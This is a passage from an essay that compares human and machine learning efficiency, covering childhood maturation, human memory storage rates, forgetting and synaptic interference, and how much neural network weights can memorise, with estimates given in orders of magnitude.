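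### Waiting, learning and copying

To find out how much of childhood is spent waiting for the brain to mature, researchers would need children who start learning something late, with more mature brains. International adoption comes close to providing them. In 2007 Jesse Snedeker and colleagues studied children from China who were between about two and a half and five and a half years old when American families adopted them. The children learned English in much the same order as infants do, starting with single words, mostly nouns, but went through the early stages faster.

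These children were too old for an immature brain to explain the order, so it seems to come from the task of learning a language. Their faster pace could come from maturity, but it could also come from already knowing a first language and several years' worth of facts about the world. Even this natural experiment therefore cannot show how many months an infant spends waiting for the brain to mature.

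Every person has to learn to read separately, but a developer can copy a trained model in minutes, so a million copies need only one training run. If Davidson and Houlden's training run of 1e28 FLOP produced a million working copies, each copy's share would be 1e22 FLOP, a hundredth of a brain's lifetime total. Copying is a huge economic advantage, but it only spreads the training computation over more copies and doesn't make the learning more efficient.

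### What skipping childhood would save

If the first six years of life were all waiting, skipping them would reduce thirty years to 24, a factor of 1.25, or 0.10 OOMs. If everything before 18 were waiting, the factor would be 2.5, or 0.40 OOMs. These upper limits apply to operations as well as elapsed time, because the 1e24 FLOP for lifetime learning includes childhood. The share of childhood that consists of waiting is a guess, but the true saving is probably near the low end, since children learn language and much else that later expertise depends on. Davidson and Houlden's factor for relevant data may already account for years that contribute little to an expert's job.

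Keeping a brain fully plastic would add little to this. If the rate of every kind of learning halved at age 17.4 and stayed there, a person would do the equivalent of 23.7 years of learning in their first 30 years, so removing the drop would increase total learning by a factor of 1.27, or 0.10 OOMs. The estimated drop is for grammar, the only skill with such an estimate, and critics dispute it. Lasting plasticity could help people more if they missed a much earlier critical period, such as the one for sharp vision, but most people learn those skills on time.

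The saving in examples is just as uncertain. An adult who learns grammar at half the earlier rate needs twice as much exposure, or 0.3 OOMs more, but only for material learned after the decline. A machine that stayed fully plastic would avoid this extra exposure but would need another way to protect its earlier skills. If limited memory helps beginners, a machine without that limit might need slightly more examples, unless its developer restricted its memory during training.

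Growing a network during training is the best-measured method here. It saves 0.1 OOMs of operations with one increase in depth and about 0.2 in Du and colleagues' stacked model. Brains do not save operations this way, so this is a small gain that machines could make beyond the brain.

Skipping years of waiting would save energy roughly in proportion to the time saved, or slightly more because a child's brain uses more power than an adult's.

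## Forgetting and limited storage

People forget much of what they learn, while a computer can keep an exact copy of every file. People are separately limited in how fast they can store new material, how much of it they retain, and how much they can hold in mind at once.

### Two bits a second

In 1986, Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research (not Rolf Landauer, who derived the minimum energy for erasing information), estimated how fast people store information in memory. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer gathered experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later, they took tests, often multiple choice, on which even a vague memory would help. He used the scores of people who had never seen the material to correct for guessing, converted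 the difference in scores into bits, and divided by the study time. The result was close to 2 bits a second for every kind of material.

People are awake for about 60% of their first thirty years, so at that storage rate they would hold about 1e9 bits by age thirty. Landauer thought such an estimate was accurate only to within an order of magnitude. It leaves out skills such as cycling, and multiplying the rate by decades ignores whatever people lose after the last test. It also measures how much people store, which may be far less than they could. Landauer (1988) made that distinction in a reply to a critic, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

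Practice can raise the rate. The essay *One Minute Every Moment* gives the example of Andrea Muzii, a memory athlete who memorised 630 digits in five minutes. A random digit carries 3.3 bits, so he memorised about 2,100 bits, or 7 bits a second.

### Memory for pictures and words

Experiments with pictures show how much people can store after a single look. In the 1970s, people viewed 10,000 scenes for a few seconds each. When later shown a pair of scenes, they could pick the one they had seen before 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so they must have recognised about 66% of the scenes and guessed the rest.

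The two scenes in a pair were usually very different, so a rough memory of each one might have been enough to choose correctly. Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, tested memory for detail by showing fourteen people 2,500 objects for three seconds each over five and a half hours. The participants then saw pairs of objects, one old and one new, and picked the one they had seen before. They were right 92.5% of the time when the new object was of a different kind, 87.6% when it was another example of the same kind, and 87.2% when it was the same object in a different position or state.

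Brady and colleagues converted these scores to bits with Landauer's method, which treats each memory as a random code and each error as two pictures sharing a code. The scores require a 17.8-bit code for each picture, which comes to 44,500 bits for 2,500 pictures, or 2.2 bits per second of the session. This rate is close to Landauer's, but the agreement is weak support because both figures rest on the same method. The codes also measure only how many pictures a person could tell apart, not how much visual detail each memory contains.

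Later work qualified the result. Cunningham, Yassa and Egeth (2015), in *Massive memory revisited*, point out that scores depend on the type of test. The Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful* describes experiments by Roy Shoval, Nurit Gronau and Tal Makovski, which suggest that people store so many pictures only when the pictures mean something to them.

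Knowledge of a language takes up surprisingly little space. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how many bits it takes to distinguish what an English speaker knows from all the plausible alternatives. They assumed 40,000 words and idioms. If each meaning is a position in 300 dimensions, at about one bit each, the meanings need 12 million bits. The sounds of the words need 400,000, their relative frequencies 80,000, and grammar only about 700. The total is about 12.5 million bits, with a range of 0.8 to 41 million.

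To learn that much by age 18, a child must store about 1,900 bits a day. At Landauer's rate, this would take 16 minutes, or under an hour at the top of the range. Storage speed therefore doesn't seem to limit how fast children learn a language. They probably spend most of their time working out what the words mean.

### What lasts for fifty years

In *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984), the psychologist Harry Bahrick tested 733 people who had learned Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier. Their knowledge declined for the first three to six years. The rest then stayed stable for up to 30 years before finally declining, even though most of them had hardly used Spanish since school. Bahrick inferred that individual pieces of knowledge lasted either less than six years or more than 25. People who had studied Spanish for longer or got better grades kept more of it.

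Such studies may exaggerate how much an expert forgets. *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?*, an article from the American teachers' union AFT, notes that the studies showing rapid forgetting mostly excluded people who had gone back to the subject. An engineer who uses calculus every week, by contrast, constantly reviews it.

A learner who keeps a fraction *f* of what they study can gain at most a factor of 1/*f* from perfect memory. For example, a student who studies 1,000 facts and keeps half of them would have 1,000 instead of 500, a gain of a factor of two, or 0.3 OOMs. The gain is smaller if the forgotten facts were the less useful ones.

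A person who reviews material can already keep nearly all of it, so perfect memory would save only the reviews. Suppose the first review comes after one day, each gap is twice as long as the one before, and each review takes a tenth of the original study time. Keeping a fact for thirty years then takes 13 reviews, which raises the total time to 2.3 times the original. If the fact becomes permanent after about five years, as some of the Spanish did, ten reviews are enough and the total is twice the original. Perfect memory would again cut study time by a factor of about two. It would reduce the number of presentations more, from 11 to 14 per fact down to one, but the extra presentations repeat the same example and require no new data.

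### Why new memories overwrite old ones

A brain stores many memories in the same synapses, so storing a new one can damage the others. Suppose that each synapse is either weak or strong, and that each new memory resets a random fraction *q* of *N* synapses. After *t* more memories, the strength of the original memory's trace, relative to the random noise from all the others, is

*q*√*N* (1 − *q*)^*t*

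The memory is lost when its trace becomes weaker than the noise. With 1e14 synapses, half of which are reset by each memory (*q* = ½), the trace starts 5 million times stronger than the noise but disappears after about 22 more memories. If the synapses are more rigid, so that each memory resets only one in 3.7 million, the trace lasts for about 3.7 million more memories, the maximum for this kind of synapse. But it starts at only 2.7 times the noise, so the brain could barely detect it even when it was new.

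Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, proposed a synapse that avoids most of this trade-off. They compare it to a row of beakers joined by tubes, where each beaker is twice as large as the one before and each tube is narrower. The level of liquid in the first beaker is the strength of the synapse. Strengthening the synapse adds liquid to that beaker, and weakening it removes liquid. The change then spreads slowly along the row. The levels in the large beakers at the far end change very slowly, and because liquid can flow both ways, these beakers pull the first one back towards its older level after a brief disturbance. In a real synapse, the beakers would correspond to chemical processes that run at different speeds.

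In this model, a trace's strength falls in proportion to 1/√*t*, so it can last for almost *N* memories instead of about √*N*. For a brain with 1e14 synapses, Benna and Fusi put the possible improvement at a factor of almost 1e7. The synapse needs few extra parts, because each additional beaker multiplies the time a memory can last. The model also explains why spaced practice works. If repetitions come too close together, the first beaker overflows, and if they come too far apart, the earlier change drains away before the next repetition.

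The calculation assumes that memories are random and unrelated, and that the brain can read every relevant synapse almost perfectly. Performance also drops sharply if the strengthening and weakening of synapses are out of balance. No real memory involves every synapse in the brain, so the true numbers must be much lower. Still, the model shows that a network can keep learning without quickly erasing what it knows, even if each synapse has a limited range of strengths.

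### Does forgetting help people generalise?

Lack of space is a poor explanation for forgetting. Richards and Frankland (2017), in *The Persistence and Transience of Memory*, cite calculations that a tenth of the brain's neurons could reliably store about a billion separate memories. They also describe experiments in which animals forget through an active process. Blocking a protein called Rac in fruit flies made their memory of an odour paired with a shock last more than a day instead of a few hours. Mice with a similar change remembered an object for at least five days, while normal mice had forgotten it by the third. Since such a simple change can prolong memory, the Algernon argument suggests that forgetting has some benefit.

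One likely benefit of forgetting is that it makes it easier to learn something that conflicts with old knowledge. When researchers switched which of two odours came with a shock, flies that forgot quickly had less trouble learning the new rule than flies that forgot slowly. Mice that grew extra neurons in the hippocampus forgot where the platform in a water maze had been, and then found its new position more efficiently. But the extra neurons did not help mice learn new pairs of places and smells that didn't conflict with what they knew. A machine could get this benefit without losing anything, by dating its records and using the newer one when two conflict.

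Richards and Frankland also argue that forgetting helps people generalise. A learner that fits every detail of its examples may pick up coincidences that do not hold elsewhere (overfitting). Someone who remembered the exact pattern on every football might be slower to notice that footballs are generally made of pentagons and hexagons. Their human example is Patient S., a man studied by the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria. S. could forget only by deliberate effort, and he had difficulty seeing what different events had in common. He is a single case, and his other unusual traits may have contributed to this difficulty.

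A rat experiment offers some support. *How the Brain Maintains Useful Memories* (Neuroscience News, 2017) reports that over several weeks, neurons at the front of the rats' cortex became less selective for details that belonged to only one of two memories. The recordings show that details fade, but not that losing them helped the rats learn.

Artificial networks are a better test, because researchers can control how much the networks store. For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained language models on data sets of different sizes. Models trained on little text memorised individual passages. The models began to predict new text better only once the data set held more information than they could store, perhaps because they then had to use the same weights for patterns that many passages shared. A brain has far more storage than data, so it might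 need to forget in order to learn general rules.

But a network can find a rule without forgetting its examples. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on part of a table of arithmetic results. The networks soon got every training example right. Much later, they began to answer the missing entries correctly too, while still getting all the training examples right. Of the methods the team tried, weight decay, which continually shrinks every weight a little, helped most. It more than halved the number of examples the networks needed compared with most of the others.

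Richards and Frankland usefully compare forgetting to weight decay, but a network under weight decay keeps seeing its training examples, so it can relearn anything it still needs. A brain usually experiences an event only once, apart from replay. The machine results therefore support preferring simple rules but give little reason to discard the data behind them. A developer can train a network with weight decay and still keep the full data set on a drive.

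### How much a network's weights can hold

To measure storage alone, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences, which contain no rule to discover. The amount the models stored rose with the size of the data set and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits stored per weight.

Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per weight for facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits in networks trained to memorise random labels.

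| Store | Bits |
|---|---|
| 2,500 pictures, at 17.8 bits each | 4e4 |
| An adult's knowledge of English | 1e7 |
| Thirty years at 2 bits a second | 1e9 |
| A model with 1 billion weights, at 3.6 bits each | 4e9 |
| DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights, at 3.6 bits each | 2e12 |
| The brain's synapses, at 1 to 5 bits each | 1e14 to 5e14 |

By these figures, a model with 300 million weights could hold everything in Landauer's estimate. A brain that stored 1e9 bits in 1e14 synapses would use only 1e-5 bits per synapse. The comparison understates what the brain stores, because Landauer did not count movement skills or what people learn about seeing and hearing. Even so, it suggests that more storage would do little to improve human learning.

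The brain's advantage is that it needs to see something fewer times to remember it. Brady's volunteers saw most pictures once. Morris and colleagues trained their models for a million steps on 2,048 sequences at a time, so each sequence in a data set of a million would appear about 2,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. Storing material in a network's weights is slow, even though a computer can save the same material perfectly as a file in one pass.

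### Catastrophic forgetting

Networks can also lose old skills long before they run out of space. Suppose a network has two weights and outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Its first task is to answer 1 when both inputs are 1. Training raises both weights from 0 to 0.5. Its second task is to answer 0 when only the first input is 1, so training lowers *w*₁ to 0. The network now gives 0.5 on the first task, although the weights 0 and 1 would solve both. If training keeps alternating between the tasks, the error on the first task halves each round and falls below 1% after seven rounds.

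Catastrophic forgetting therefore results largely from the order in which examples arrive. Replaying old examples and penalizing changes to important weights both reduce it, and mistake gating cuts the number of old examples a network has to keep. None of these methods prevents forgetting completely. Even with consolidation and dreaming, the system that Behrouz and colleagues introduced in 2026 lost or failed to store about half of the facts it was given.

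Another option is to leave the old weights alone and train a small set of new ones, called an adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that an adapter on one language model stored at least 2 bits per weight, so 500 million extra weights could hold a lifetime's 1e9 bits. But on several models, when the data set was too large for the study's 16,000 training steps, the adapter learned the general statistics of the sequences without measurably memorising any of them.

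### Working memory, context windows and external memory

People can hold very little in mind at once. George Miller's classic figure was about seven items, such as unrelated digits. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* describes Nelson Cowan's later estimate of about four chunks, or meaningful groups. Someone who recognises 911, 007, 101 and 123 can hold twelve digits as four chunks. The limit also depends on the material, ranging from about eight digits or six words to only one or two shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which people recalled about three chunks when they could not silently repeat the words to themselves.

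A language model's nearest equivalent is its context window, the text it can use at one time, which can hold several books. A model can learn from this text without changing its weights. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit in such tests came from the translated examples rather than the grammar explanations. A learner therefore needs more than access to the text, which fits the gains that Lee, Zhang and colleagues got from having models reread it.

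Developers can also connect a network to an external memory. In 2016 Adam Santoro and colleagues trained a network that could write to and search such a memory. They used many short tasks, in each of which the network had to learn five unfamiliar handwritten characters. After seeing one example of a new character, the network recognised the next example 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a standard network without the external memory. The next example was in different handwriting, so the network had to generalise rather than look up a copy. The network with external memory learned better from few examples, but only after long practice on similar tasks.

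In larger systems, external memory has mostly improved recall. In 2020 Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues built a language model that could look up similar passages in a stored text while predicting the next word. A model trained on 100 million tokens, with 3 billion to search, reached a perplexity of 13.7, while the same model trained on all 3 billion reached a worse 15.2. The lookup avoided most of the training but added a search to every prediction. In 2024 Shangyi Geng, Wenting Zhao and Alexander Rush found that this method did well when the answer depended on recalling a pattern, but badly when the model had to combine several pieces of information. It often failed to combine them even when the search returned exactly the right passages.

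### What perfect memory would save

If people keep half of what they study, perfect retention would save at most a factor of 2, or 0.3 OOMs, in operations, examples and elapsed time. Half is an assumption, because the share people keep varies with the subject, how deeply they study it and how much they use it later. The estimate is higher if it is based on the 10 bits a second that people can handle and the 2 bits a second they store. If the whole difference were avoidable loss, perfect retention would save a factor of 5, or 0.7 OOMs, but the two rates come from different tasks.

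The saving from not forgetting could disappear if the learner also lost whatever forgetting does for generalisation. In Power and colleagues' tests, weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, an effect as large as the gain from keeping the forgotten half. A machine can probably avoid this loss by storing its data separately from its general rules.

By Landauer's estimate, the brain uses so little of its storage space that adding more would save nothing. A larger working memory might let a person learn from fewer examples, especially when the material has many interacting parts, but no experiment has measured this effect. Energy use would fall roughly in proportion to the number of operations, because storing memories takes very little of the brain's power.
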